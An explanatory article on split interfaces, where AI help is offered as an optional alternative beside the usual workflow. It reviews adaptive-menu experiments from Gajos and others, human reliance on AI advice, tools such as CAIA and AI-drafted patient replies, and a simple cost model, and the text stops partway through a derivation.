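# Split interfaces in AI-assisted decision making

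## What is a split interface?

A split interface is a software design that leaves a person's usual way of doing a task unchanged and offers the computer's help separately, as an optional alternative. In many word processors, for example, the font menu starts with copies of a few fonts the writer is likely to want, followed by the full alphabetical list. A writer who notices Helvetica among the copies can click it there, but it is always in the full list too.

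The name comes from research on adaptive interfaces, that is, software that adjusts its own menus and buttons to suit each user. Krzysztof Gajos, a computer scientist now at Harvard, has worked on the design with various colleagues since 2005. The clearest definition dates from 2008, when Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, described an interface that copies the functions a user will probably need next into a special area, clearly marked as the place where things change. Everything outside that area stays put. The usual route is then the way the person would do the task without the AI, still complete and available. The AI route is the optional second way, which starts from whatever the AI offers. ("AI" is a generous word for some of the early versions, which simply kept track of the most recently used commands.)

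Copying makes the AI route optional and means that a wrong prediction does little harm. Findlater and Gajos (2009), in *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, count whether to make adaptation optional among the more important choices a designer makes. They illustrate it with a menu of six items, A to F, in which the software predicts that the user will want D or F. In mandatory adaptation, the software moves D and F to the top, so everyone who opens the menu gets the new layout, including someone who reached for D in its old fourth place. In elective adaptation, the software puts copies of D and F at the top and keeps A to F in order below them, so the user can skip the copies and use the familiar list.

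Mistakes do little harm for the same reason. Looking back on the work in a 2025 podcast, Motorola Solutions' *The Fragile Science of Human-AI Teams with Professor Krzysztof Gajos*, Gajos said that people lost nothing when the system guessed wrongly or they were not paying attention. That slightly overstates the case because, as Findlater and Gajos had pointed out, a person must spend some effort checking whether a useful copy has appeared. In the Windows XP Start Menu, which copied often-used programs to its top level, users had to glance there deliberately before opening the full list. A glance takes little effort, but someone who checks at every step and rarely finds a useful copy repeatedly wastes that effort.

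### From moved fonts to copied buttons

The idea grew out of split menus. Sears and Shneiderman (1994), in *Split Menus*, proposed dividing a long menu into two sections, with the most frequently chosen items on top and the rest below. They suggested putting about four items in the top section and kept both sections in the menu's usual order, so that people could search each one as they would have searched the whole menu. Their example was also a font menu, in which Courier moved from sixth place to first, Helvetica from ninth to second, and New York from twentieth to twenty-second.

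Sears and Shneiderman's formula for the expected benefit weighs such gains against the losses. It multiplies how often people choose each item by how far the item has moved, converts the result into seconds, and adds up the results for the whole menu. The formula uses the logarithm of position for familiar items, because people move the pointer straight to them, and position itself for unfamiliar ones, because people read down the list until they find them. It has no term for the mistake of reaching for Courier in its old place, which people could easily make because Sears and Shneiderman moved the frequent items without leaving copies behind. This omission mattered less in their own study because, as Findlater and Gajos note, the layout changed only once. People have no time to learn a menu that changes after every selection.

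In *Fast And Robust Interface Generation for Ubiquitous Applications*, Gajos, Christianson and colleagues (2005) copied functions to a new place instead of moving them, and called the result a split interface. Their system, Supple, automatically generated interfaces for desktop computers, phones and other devices. Each interface had a static part, which always kept the same organisation, and a dynamic part, which held shortcuts to functions that the user needed often but could not reach quickly. In one print dialog, switching the page to landscape took four clicks. For a user who did this repeatedly, Supple added a one-click landscape shortcut in an area labelled "Common Activities" and left the rest of the dialog unchanged.

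Supple chose its shortcuts by simulation. It replayed a record of the person's past actions, counted the clicks they would have needed with and without each candidate shortcut, and added the one that saved the most. It repeated this until it ran out of space or useful candidates. The count rests on the assumption that people always use the most convenient copy, in which case an extra copy can never do harm. But this assumption holds only for someone who knows what is in the Common Activities area without looking, and the count does not include the effort of looking there.

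A year later, Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues tested the design in Microsoft Word, in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*. They added a toolbar with copies of up to eight buttons and left Word's own toolbars unchanged. People preferred this version to unmodified Word and worked faster with it in a timed task. The researchers observed that the Start Menu and the font menus in Microsoft Office already copied items in this way. Gajos does not claim the idea as his own, saying "We're not inventors" in the Motorola Solutions podcast.

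He does offer a wider description there, in which the AI's shortcut or solution is "an alternative to how you would normally do things". People with some attention to spare can try it, and everyone else can carry on as usual. The word "solution" makes this description wider because a shortcut takes users to a command they have already decided to use, while a solution answers a question they may not have settled, such as which diagnosis fits a patient or whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit. The menu and toolbar experiments included no questions of that kind.

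A split interface is also easy to confuse with a split screen, which is only a layout. *CAIA in Practice* (2026) describes a support system for text-based online counselling with a "split-screen design": the email conversation with the client is on the left, and the AI functions are in collapsible panels on the right. Counsellors open the panels when they want help, so this split screen does offer something like an AI route. If the panels instead showed a suggested answer on every case for the counsellor to accept or reject, the design would be a recommendation overlay, even though the screen would still be split. A split interface can also have a single column, as a font menu does.

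### Advice, reliance and decision quality

In AI-assisted decision making, an AI system gives a recommendation on a case and a person makes the final decision. For example, a doctor examines a patient, the system suggests a diagnosis, and the doctor decides on the final diagnosis. Researchers want to know how good the final decisions are and how people use the advice.

Decision quality usually means the share of final decisions that are correct. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice, and 16 of them reported accuracy in this sense. Reliance is the behaviour of adopting the advice. It differs from trust, which is an attitude, because a person may think poorly of a system and still have to use it.

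Overreliance means following wrong AI advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it matches the patient's symptoms. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects or ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

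Accuracy alone does not reveal which cells people are in. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. One person accepts every recommendation and gets 80 cases right. Another accepts 70 of the 80 right recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, and also gets 80 cases right, because rejecting the other 10 wrong ones produced correct answers. The first person overrelied on all the wrong advice and never underrelied. The second overrelied on half the wrong advice and underrelied on an eighth of the right advice. (With more than two possible answers the arithmetic gets worse, since someone can reject a wrong answer and then pick a different wrong answer.)

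*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of how well people catch AI errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone, because someone who rejects everything catches every error.

Researchers disagree about what to count as reliance on the AI, and the disagreement matters more than usual for a split interface. The simplest method counts a person as relying on the AI if their final decision matches its advice. But the person might have reached the same answer anyway, so many experiments ask for an initial answer, show the advice, and then allow a revision. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used some version of this procedure. It also allows more specific measures. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9 percent of the opportunities for the AI to correct them, and the AI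 misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where their initial answer was right.

A person using a split interface may never form an initial answer, because they can take the AI route instead of the usual one. A person who stays on the usual route may never see the advice, but if their answer happens to match the AI's, the simplest method of measuring reliance wrongly counts them as having relied on it. An experiment on an optional AI therefore has to record who looked at the advice as well as what they decided. Otherwise, a drop in overreliance could mean either that people evaluated the advice better or that fewer of them read it.

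The last measure is complementarity, meaning that the person and AI together do better than either alone. If the AI alone gets 80 cases right and the person alone gets 75, the pair must get at least 81. Gajos recalls in the podcast that the whole research community expected this, reasonably, because people and machines know different things. But usually, when the AI was better than the average person, people with AI support did somewhat better than people without it but worse than the AI alone. Gajos and his colleagues got some insight into why when they looked separately at cases with right and wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, people often followed it and did much worse than they would have done unaided.

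### From commands to judgements

An optional AI did little harm when it guessed wrongly in a menu, but it may not help people make decisions, because they may not be able to tell when it is wrong. In the 2008 toolbar study, Gajos and colleagues showed participants a picture of the button they had to click. If the adaptive toolbar held the wrong buttons, participants could see that at a glance and go to the ordinary menus. A doctor weighing a diagnosis has no picture of the right answer. A wrong suggestion may look just as good as a right one, and the AI's mistake can then lead to a wrong decision, which is far more serious than a brief delay.

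When people use AI to make judgements, a designer can always make the AI route optional but cannot guarantee that its errors will do little harm. That depends on whether people can recognise the errors, which the experiments on choosing commands did not test. In 2009, Findlater and Gajos confined their account to controls such as menus and toolbars and explicitly excluded recommender systems, which adapt information content. Extending the account to judgements is therefore an inference. It is partly reasonable, since a person who never looks at bad advice cannot be misled by it, but that person also gets no benefit from good advice.

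Six searches in December 2026, covering a preprint server, a medical index and the open web, found no decision experiment that uses the term "split interface", only the work on menus and toolbars by Gajos and his colleagues. The searches were not exhaustive, and researchers may have tested the same structure under another name. The most similar experiments study advice on request, in which the AI's advice stays hidden until the person asks for it. These test one part of the design, the freedom to decide without the AI.

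## What did the original experiments with software toolbars find?

The 2006 experiments in Microsoft Word are the main evidence that people like a split interface and work faster with one. Earlier research had produced both good and bad adaptive interfaces without explaining what made the difference. Gajos and colleagues therefore built three adaptive interfaces that used the same prediction in different ways, and compared them with a version of Word that never changed.

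### Copying, moving and highlighting

The Split Interface added an extra toolbar with copies of up to eight buttons, some from inside pop-up menus and some from Word's ordinary toolbars.

The Moving Interface moved buttons the user was likely to need from the pop-up menus to the main toolbar, near the menus they came from. The items left in the menu shifted to fill the gap, and the buttons on the toolbar slid sideways to make room. When too many moved buttons accumulated in a row, one went back to its original place.

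The Visual Popout Interface left everything where it was and coloured the buttons the user was likely to need magenta. If a button was inside a menu, the button that opened the menu turned magenta too.

In theory the Moving Interface should have saved the most effort, because it promoted only buttons that were hard to reach, while the Split toolbar used some of its eight places for buttons that were already one click away. But Gajos and colleagues suspected that people would also notice the drawbacks of an adaptation, such as a wrong prediction or the effort of finding out that something had changed. They expected these drawbacks to be small for copying buttons, moderate for moving them, and small to moderate for highlighting them. They also expected highlighting to bring little benefit.

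### Realistic tasks

In the first experiment, 26 experienced users of Office-style software tried all four versions of Word in a two-hour session. With each version they added 16 missing shapes and arrows to a flowchart, recoloured parts of a table of quotations, and finished a poster about a country. They filled in a questionnaire after each version and ranked all four at the end.

People rated Split significantly higher than Visual Popout and unchanged Word, but not significantly higher than Moving. They did not rate Moving significantly higher than unchanged Word. Gajos and colleagues also reported a significant preference for Split in the final rankings. However, they used a Friedman test, which checks only whether the four rankings differ somewhere and does not compare Split with Moving in particular.

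In his doctoral dissertation, *Automatically Generating Personalized User Interfaces*, Gajos (2008) later reanalysed the same answers with a method better suited to ratings. On a seven-point scale, Split averaged 6.08, Moving and unchanged Word both averaged about 5.5, and Visual Popout averaged 3.71. This time Split was rated significantly higher than all the others, including Moving.

That analysis pooled 1,066 answers, but they came from 26 people who gave 41 each. Someone who likes an interface will tend to rate it well on every question, so the pooled answers contain less information than 1,066 independent answers would. Split also came first on the single question about satisfaction, which each participant answered once per interface. The reasonable evidence that participants preferred copying to moving comes from that question, not from the pooled analysis.

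The answers to individual questions suggest why. People found Split less confusing than Moving, rating them 6.19 and 5.08 on a scale where 7 meant the least confusion. They also felt as much in control with Split's extra toolbar as with unchanged Word (6.12 for both).

Several participants said they liked being able to decide whether to use the new toolbar. A few liked having all the tools for the current job in one place. Others preferred Moving because the promoted buttons appeared where they were already looking, although some complained that buttons had disappeared from menus or shifted along the toolbar.

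In the tasks most like real work, people liked the split interface, but it did not measurably speed them up. They spent so much of each task reading, comparing and deciding that saving a second on a button made no visible difference. The only significant difference in task times was that Visual Popout was slower in the quotations task, which the researchers attributed to how they had implemented it.

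### Timed clicks

In the second experiment, Gajos and colleagues removed most of the thinking from the task so that they could measure speed. Word displayed a picture of a button, and the participant found that button, clicked it, and moved on to the next. Each run had 52 clicks, and the first 12 were a warm-up. Every target was inside a pop-up menu, so a correct prediction always saved a step.

Eight researchers who knew Office well took part. They used unchanged Word and the Split and Moving interfaces, but not Visual Popout, because the team could not get it to run as fast as the others. The team chose the sequence of targets so that the software had promoted the right button 30 percent of the time in some runs and 70 percent in others.

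Participants were significantly faster with Split than with unchanged Word (p = .003). If the two were equally fast, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about three experiments out of a thousand. For Moving, the figure was about seven in a hundred (p = .073), slightly above the usual cut-off of five in a hundred.

| Version of Word | What happened to a likely button | Average rating, realistic tasks (out of 7) | Speed in the timed task |
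|---|---|---|---|
| **Split** | Copied to an extra toolbar | 6.08 | Faster than unchanged Word (p = .003) |
| **Moving** | Moved to the main toolbar | About 5.5 | Possibly faster than unchanged Word (p = .073) |
| **Visual Popout** | Turned magenta | 3.71 | Not tested |
| **Unchanged** | Nothing | About 5.5 | Baseline |

Both p-values in the last column come from comparisons with unchanged Word, so they don't show that Split was faster than Moving. The researchers also compared Split and Moving directly and found no significant difference, but an experiment with eight people can easily miss a real one. Gajos and colleagues did not publish average times for the three interfaces, so readers can't tell from their account how much time Split saved or whether it was slightly faster than Moving.

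The accuracy of the predictions mattered a great deal. Both adaptive designs were faster at 70 percent than at 30 percent, and people also used the Split toolbar differently. When the button they needed was in both places, they clicked the copy 93.1 percent of the time in the more accurate runs and 81.0 percent in the less accurate ones. Multiplying these figures by how often a useful copy was there at all gives about 65 clicks in every 100 on the extra toolbar at the higher accuracy and about 24 at the lower. Most of that drop occurred simply because there were fewer useful copies, but people also passed over more of the useful copies that were there. (In the Motorola Solutions podcast, Gajos says a later experiment linked regular use of the copies to need for cognition, a trait that describes how much someone enjoys thinking that the task does not require.)

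Participants were less enthusiastic about Split this time. Many said it was not very useful because they had to look in two places for every button, and they found Moving more convenient in that respect. The 2006 analysis found that people felt more efficient with both adaptive versions than with unchanged Word, but this difference disappeared when Gajos reanalysed the answers for his dissertation.

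Opinions probably changed because the tasks differed. People making a poster could gather their tools in one place and then work on the poster, while people who only had to find buttons noticed how far away the extra toolbar was. Both experiments matter when applying these results to decisions. A decision takes at least as much thought as making a poster, but all the evidence on speed comes from the button task, which didn't require that kind of thought.

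### Why copying did well

Gajos and colleagues explained the results by comparing each design's perceived benefit with its perceived cost. They calculated benefit from people's answers to the questions about efficiency and performance, and cost from their answers about mental demand, physical demand, frustration and confusion. Split had the highest benefit and the lowest cost, even though Moving should have saved more trips into menus.

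In their view, Split's drawbacks were small because it was stable and never altered the familiar parts of Word. Gajos added a second reason in his dissertation, which was that users could choose whether to use the adaptation in Split but not in Moving or Visual Popout.

This is a sensible explanation, but the experiments did not isolate it. Split and Moving differed in whether they left the original buttons in place, but also in which buttons they promoted and where they put them. In the second experiment, the Split toolbar had room for eight promoted buttons, while Moving had room for four in each toolbar row. A cleaner test would promote the same buttons to the same spot and vary only whether the originals stayed.

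Stability also seems to matter less when people have not learned the layout. Gajos and colleagues were surprised by the success of an adaptive menu that Greenberg and Witten tested in 1985, because it rearranged itself drastically after each adaptation. They suggested that the menu, with more than a thousand entries, was too big for anyone to remember where things were, so rearranging it did not disrupt any habits.

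A drawback of putting the copies in a separate area is poor locality, meaning that the AI's suggestions appear far from where the person is already looking. Gajos's dissertation also includes the 2008 toolbar study, in which he and his colleagues deliberately put the extra toolbar so far away that the 23 participants had to shift their gaze to check it. Participants used a helpful copy 70.6 percent of the time when the toolbar was 50 percent accurate, and 86.4 percent of the time when it was 70 percent accurate. Ten of them said they wished the toolbar were closer to the original buttons.

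Sixteen people did additional runs with an eye tracker. After seeing the next target, they looked first at the extra toolbar 79 percent of the time when it was more accurate and 66 percent when it was less accurate. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people learn whether a glance at the toolbar is likely to help and adjust how often they look at it.

The 2008 study also compared a toolbar that followed a simple rule, showing the eight most recently used buttons, with one whose contents changed at random but were right as often as the researchers had planned. People felt more in control with the simple rule but were no faster. Greater accuracy cut the average run from 197 seconds to 177. Gajos concluded that an accurate machine-learning system that people don't understand might sometimes serve them better than a rule they do. The study didn't time people using unchanged Word,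 so it isn't evidence that a split interface beats an ordinary one.

Visual Popout moved nothing, but people disliked it most, so stability alone is not enough. Gajos's explanation in the podcast is that people remembered a button in its normal colour, so it looked unfamiliar once it turned magenta and they looked at it last. *Ephemeral Adaptation*, a 2009 paper by Findlater, Moffatt and colleagues, measured how fast people were with highlighting in menus instead of toolbars. It did not find highlighting faster than an ordinary menu, even when the predictions were right 79 percent of the time.

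Their own design had more success. The predicted items appeared as soon as the menu opened, and the rest took half a second to fade in. People were faster with this menu than with an ordinary one when the predictions were accurate, and not significantly slower when only half were right. Like a split interface, the menu kept every item in its place, but it showed the predicted items where people were looking.

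### The split menus of 1994 and 2004

Gajos and colleagues also drew on two earlier, seemingly contradictory studies of split menus. The menus in both studies moved frequently used items to the top instead of copying them there.

Sears and Shneiderman first tested their split menus on people doing their normal work, six at the University of Maryland and eleven at NASA. The participants used their usual font menus for four weeks, then split menus for five. The average time to choose a font fell by 17 percent at NASA, and at Maryland by 27 percent in Microsoft Word and 58 percent in MacWrite. Everyone used the old menu first and no comparison group kept it, so something other than the new layout may have contributed.

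A controlled experiment with 36 people found a smaller benefit. Split menus were significantly faster than alphabetical ones only when the popular items would otherwise have been near the bottom. In that case, after some practice, people took an average of 1.43 seconds to choose an item from a split menu and 1.67 seconds from an alphabetical one. Splitting the menu made no significant difference when the popular items were already near the top.

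Ten years later, in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, Findlater and McGrenere tested a menu whose top section could change after every selection. Their 27 participants made a sequence of 200 selections and then repeated it. The sequence came from an office assistant's real use of Word, with the commands replaced with the names of cities, drinks and so on. On the second pass, participants averaged 332 seconds with the changing menu and 307 seconds with a fixed split menu.

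Gajos and colleagues blamed the pace of change, which they suspected made the menu harder to predict. If an item may leave the top section at any moment, people can rely only on its original place. A split interface should help because it copies the item to the top section and keeps the original where it was.

Sears and Shneiderman had considered leaving copies of the moved items in their original places, but they expected no benefit because people in their experiment looked through the top section first anyway. That conclusion was reasonable for a menu that doesn't change, but it is less convincing for one that is always changing, where it helps to be able to skip the top section and go straight to a familiar spot.

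The two studies used different baselines, however, so they conflict less than they seem to. Sears and Shneiderman compared split menus with ordinary ones. Findlater and McGrenere compared their changing menu with the best possible fixed split menu. They chose its top four items by counting the selections participants were about to make, which a real designer couldn't know. Some of the 25-second gap may therefore be due to the fixed menu's better-chosen items rather than to its staying the same.

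Findlater and McGrenere's data also allow a comparison close to the one Sears and Shneiderman made. A third menu let people choose the top items themselves, but only after the first pass, so on that pass it was an ordinary menu without a split. People took 411 seconds with it, 354 with the changing menu and 327 with the fixed split menu. Findlater and McGrenere did not report a test of the difference between the ordinary and changing menus, but the changing menu appears to have been considerably faster. Constant change probably removed only part of the benefit of splitting the menu.

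Even so, a split does not help everywhere. Findlater and colleagues noted in *Ephemeral Adaptation* that only the original 1994 work had shown split menus beating ordinary single-level menus on a desktop computer. The successes came when the split saved people a step, such as opening another menu or scrolling on a small screen. In 2025, Gaspar-Figueiredo, Vanderdonckt and colleagues wrote in *User Experience with Adaptive User Interfaces* that there was still no consensus on how well adaptive menus perform. They tested twenty designs, and their split menu was again the kind without copies.

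### How later accounts changed the result

Later descriptions of the 2006 experiments are more favourable to copying than the data. In their 2009 review, Findlater and Gajos wrote that the split interface was "faster and preferred" compared with the original split menu, and cited the 2006 paper. That paper instead compared Split with the Moving Interface, a toolbar design inspired by the same idea as the split menu, and found no significant difference in speed or ratings.

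In the 2025 Motorola Solutions podcast, Gajos said that the moving design "was actually slower and less preferred". The dissertation supports the claim about preference, but neither analysis shows that Moving was slower. The direct comparison with Split found no significant difference in speed, and Moving was if anything faster than unchanged Word. Gajos explained that people sometimes went to a button's old place, did not find it, and had to look around. This fits the complaints about vanishing buttons, but the researchers did not report how often it happened or how much time it took.

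The wording of the 2006 paper makes this mistake easy. In their discussion, Gajos and colleagues wrote that Moving had not significantly improved performance or satisfaction and that Split had improved both. Each statement correctly describes a comparison with unchanged Word, but side by side they seem to show that Split outperformed Moving. *Ephemeral Adaptation*, published in the same year as the review, accurately reports that the split toolbar was faster than a static toolbar and that people preferred it.

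## How is a split interface built when the task is a decision?

In the toolbar experiments, both routes led to the same button. When the task is a decision, the usual route leads to the person's own answer, and the AI route may lead to a different one. The designer has to decide how to keep the usual route complete, where to put the AI's offer, what makes it appear, what it contains, and how the person returns to working without it.

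CAIA, the support system for online counsellors, is a useful example because its design is close to a split interface and its developers logged how counsellors used it. The table compares it with the extra toolbar from 2006.

| Design choice | Extra toolbar in Word | CAIA |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual route** | Every original button stays in place | The email conversation stays on the left |
| **Place of the offer** | A separate toolbar | Panels to the right of the conversation |
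| **What reveals it** | Nothing, because it is always visible | The counsellor opens a panel |
| **Contents** | Copies of up to eight buttons | Summaries, a diagram, hypotheses and suggestions |
| **Way back** | Click the original button | Close the panel and keep writing |

### Keeping the usual route complete

A toolbar keeps the usual route complete if all the old buttons are still there. For a decision, the person must also be able to see all the evidence they would normally see, reach an answer and record it without opening or responding to the AI's suggestion. If the software won't close a case until the person accepts or rejects a suggestion, the usual route is gone, even if the screen layout hasn't changed.

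*Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) describes three ways for an AI agent to add help to an existing interface: inserting something new, changing how existing elements look, and rearranging them. The researchers ruled out removing elements, so that people keep all the original functions. This guarantee is weaker than a split interface's, because the agent may still fade or move controls, and only inserting leaves the usual route unchanged.

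CAIA does something similar to copying with its subject lines. Clients often write to counsellors under subject lines like "Help" or "Problem". CAIA generates a more descriptive one and displays it next to the original, so the counsellor can find the thread more easily and still see the client's own words. Unlike CAIA's other AI functions, which counsellors can leave unopened, the generated subject line appears automatically.

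An interface can easily keep the usual route available but still change it. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied a Dutch hospital where software drafted answers to patients' questions. Clinicians could start from the draft or from a blank reply, and they chose the draft 58 percent of the time. The screen showed the draft with the patient's message before the clinician chose, so someone who picked the blank reply might already have read the AI's answer. A stricter split interface would hide the draft until the clinician asked for it.

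### Where the offer sits

Better locality is mostly an advantage for toolbars. Findlater and Gajos argue that people are more likely to discover a helpful adaptation by chance if it appears where they are already looking. Locality has a drawback in decision tasks, because it is hard to avoid reading a suggested answer beside the evidence before making your own decision.

A designer can avoid this problem by putting the advice button close to where the user is working and hiding the advice until the user asks for it. *PeerPen* (2026) describes a writing tool for people who answer posts on a mental health forum. Its "Generate" and "Improve" buttons are inside the comment box, but the suggestions appear only after a click.

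The prototype in *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026) shows a video call in the left panel and an AI panel on the right, which provides summaries and keywords for follow-up questions. The interviewer switches the AI on before the first question and off when the interview ends. In between, the interviewer can ignore individual suggestions, but the panel stays in view.

The AI's output is closest to the evidence when software draws it directly on top, for example by colouring the suspicious areas of a chest scan. Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, reviewed 43 papers on AI interfaces for health professionals and interviewed 12 health professionals about the designs. Two of the 12 raised the risk of confusing the AI's marks with the patient's data. Sheng and colleagues suggest letting users choose whether to display the marks, which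 would let them routinely view the scan without marks again.

### What makes it appear

An offer can be visible all the time in its own area, appear on request, or appear after the person has decided.

Keeping AI help always visible saves a click, but it gives people more to read even when they don't need help. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4 percent of the responses AI drafted for them. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80 percent that nobody answered, and the researchers concluded that this added to the work of reviewing messages.

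CAIA updates most of its panels after each message from the client, but the counsellor sees the new contents only on request, by opening a panel. A system can also take some initiative without imposing its advice. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) distinguishes between staying silent, asking whether the person wants support, and assisting directly. Asking leaves the choice open but interrupts the person. One participant pointed out that the same person may want help at some points in a session and not at others, so a single setting chosen at the start may not be enough.

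Sheng and colleagues call the third option "Delayed Prediction". In one system they reviewed, ophthalmologists had to submit their own assessment of a patient's eyes before seeing the AI's results. Nine of the 12 professionals thought Delayed Prediction might help novices most. Three said an urgent warning, such as a high risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), should appear immediately.

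Delaying the AI's answer makes people work through the decision in the usual way first, so it protects their independent judgement but can't save them the work of forming it. If the AI's answer then appears on every case, the interface also isn't split.

There is some evidence that the order in which people see information affects their judgment even when they see all of it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to rate four products after reading customer reviews and an AI summary, in one order or the other. On a five-point scale, the summary moved people's attitudes towards its verdict by about 0.9 points when they read it first, and by about 0.4 when they read it after the reviews. The reviews had a similar influence whether people read them first or second.

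The study used a shopping task without right answers. Participants could not skip the summary, so the study tested the order of reading but not the freedom to ignore the AI. Still, the result is a reason to show a decision aid only after the person has looked at the case, particularly if the aid gives a verdict.

### What the offer contains

The AI route may start from an answer, some evidence or a draft. CAIA mostly offers evidence and ideas. Four of its panels extract information from the client's messages: what the client wants from counselling, a summary of each message, the client's current circumstances, and a diagram of the people in the client's life. Two more panels interpret the case. Hypotheses offers possible explanations of how those people affect each other, and Methodological Suggestions offers possible next steps for the counsellor, such as a question to ask or an exercise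 to set.

Evidence is easiest to check when it links to its source. In several of CAIA's panels, counsellors can hover over a quotation mark to see the passage behind a statement, or click to jump to it in the client's message. A counsellor can check a claim about the client's housing this way in a few seconds, but a hypothesis about a family conflict takes longer because no single sentence in an email settles it.

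Drafts have a different weakness in that they can leave things out. *For the record*, a review of software that turns recorded consultations into clinical notes, points out that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader must notice what is missing. A clinician who writes the note from scratch may also forget things, but has to think about what belongs in it.

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that the difference between informing people with evidence and steering them with answers is not so clear. They asked 25 doctors training in intensive care to think aloud while choosing treatments for patients with sepsis. Some AI displays recommended a treatment, while others predicted the patient's risk, listed unusual features of the case or showed what other clinicians had done in similar cases.

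One patient might have had too much fluid in his body. Of the 19 doctors whose display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid, 12 considered giving them, and nine of those 12 did. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. The groups were small, and some displays did more than mention the drugs. But Sivaraman and colleagues observed that naming a plan could be enough to make a doctor consider it, whatever else the display showed about it.

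The influence was sometimes useful. When a display flagged another patient's history of heart valve disease, four of the five doctors who saw it looked for further signs of how her heart was working. They concluded that she could tolerate more fluid, the opposite of what the flag seemed to imply. Such evidence gives people something to investigate, and they may discover that the AI's hint was misleading.

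### Getting back to the usual route

Abandoning a draft takes more work than ignoring a copied button, since someone who dislikes the copy can click the original. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians started from the AI's draft 529 times, but in 302 of those replies, less than a tenth of the wording matched the draft. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues thought that some of these clinicians had opened the draft by mistake. These replies took a median of 100 seconds to write, compared with 88 seconds for replies that began blank. Clinicians chose where to start, so the difference may partly reflect harder messages, but deleting a draft and starting again also takes time.

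*PeerPen* divides its advice into separate changes. For each one, the writer sees the text to remove and the proposed replacement, and can apply or ignore the change without affecting the others. The writer can therefore reject a bad suggestion after reading one sentence, without having to undo a whole draft.

A button can't make a person forget an answer they have read. When the task is a decision, the most reliable way for them to return to their own opinion is to form it before opening what the AI offers, and perhaps write it down. One doctor in the sepsis study wanted to form an opinion first, saying of the display of unusual features, "I still want to look through first myself".

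### How counsellors used CAIA

The field evaluation in *CAIA in Practice* lasted four weeks and involved 34 professional counsellors. Thirteen trained students played the clients, acting out realistic cases by email. The 36 conversations contained 321 messages, and CAIA produced 1,257 AI outputs.

The counsellors opened CAIA's panels 1,128 times, not counting openings by three who declined to have their use tracked. They opened Methodological Suggestions most often (190 times), followed by Hypotheses (178). About 15 percent of the openings were of two ordinary tools, for taking notes and highlighting text.

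Counsellors had at least one panel open in 52.94 percent of the sessions in which they were typing a reply. In 9.63 percent of sessions, that panel was the notepad, so an AI panel was open in about 43 percent. In the rest, counsellors wrote without AI output in view, although they may have read some beforehand.

These figures show that professionals will often use an AI route they could ignore. The figures probably overstate how often, because the researchers had asked the counsellors to explore the AI tools and record their opinions. The counsellors also tended to open the panels in the order they appeared on the screen, as people do when they are exploring. They were working outside their normal counselling platforms, so even the usual route was partly new to them.

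The counsellors left 25 positive comments and 33 negative ones. The diagram of the client's relationships received 14 of the negative comments and one of the positive ones, because it showed people in the wrong roles and some institutions twice. Excluding comments on the diagram, CAIA received 24 positive comments and 19 negative ones. Counsellors also complained about summaries that left out crucial information and statements with no basis in the client's messages.

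The Hypotheses panel received seven negative comments and three positive ones, yet counsellors kept returning to it. The researchers take this as a sign that a debatable idea can prompt useful reflection. That is plausible, but counsellors may have returned partly because they were asked for feedback.

Counsellors often moved between the Hypotheses panel and the overview of the client's circumstances, apparently to check the ideas against the facts. But the AI had written both, so if it had misread an email, the same mistake could appear in both panels, and counsellors would have to read the email to find it.

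The evaluation measured whether counsellors accepted CAIA. It had no comparison group and did not record which AI outputs were right, so it tests whether people take up an optional AI route but cannot show whether doing so improves their counselling.

### When a look saves time

A simple calculation shows when it is worth looking at an optional offer. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the usual route takes a time t_usual, the AI's shortcut takes t_short, and looking at the offer takes c. Let p be the chance that the offer is useful. Someone who never looks always spends t_usual. Someone who looks spends, on average:

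**c + p × t_short + (1 − p) × t_usual**

Looking is faster if the time it saves on average is greater than the time it takes:

**p(t_usual − t_short) > c**

Suppose the usual route takes 6 seconds, the shortcut takes 2, and looking at the offer takes 1. Looking saves time on average only if the probability p that the offer is useful is above 0.25. At p = 0.7, a person who looks takes 4.2 seconds on average. At p = 0.3, the average is 5.8 seconds, so looking saves too little to be worth much.

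The calculation assumes that the person knows immediately whether the offer is useful. This is reasonable when they are looking for a button, but they have to read a draft to judge it, so c can be large.

In Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues' study, when clinicians kept a substantial part of the draft, they spent a median of 74 seconds writing, 14 seconds less than with a blank reply. But they also spent 53 seconds reading before they started, compared with 34. The median total was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without, not a significant difference. Replies based on drafts were longer, at 54 words instead of 34, so clinicians may have used some of the saved time to write more.

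Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend more time editing an AI reply than they would need to write their own. If the shortcut takes longer than the usual route (t_short > t_usual), using it wastes time no matter how often a draft is available.

### When a wrong answer looks right

The time calculation leaves out wrong suggestions that look right. A second invented example shows how much decision accuracy depends on spotting them. Let h be the person's accuracy when deciding alone, a the AI's accuracy, and d the chance that the person spots a wrong suggestion and then decides alone. Assume for now that the person always accepts right suggestions, and that the AI's errors are independent of the person's, meaning that cases the AI gets wrong are no harder for the person than any others.

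When the AI is right, which happens with probability a, the final decision is right. When the AI is wrong, the decision is right only if the person spots the error and then finds the right answer. The person's accuracy on the cases where they consult the AI is therefore:

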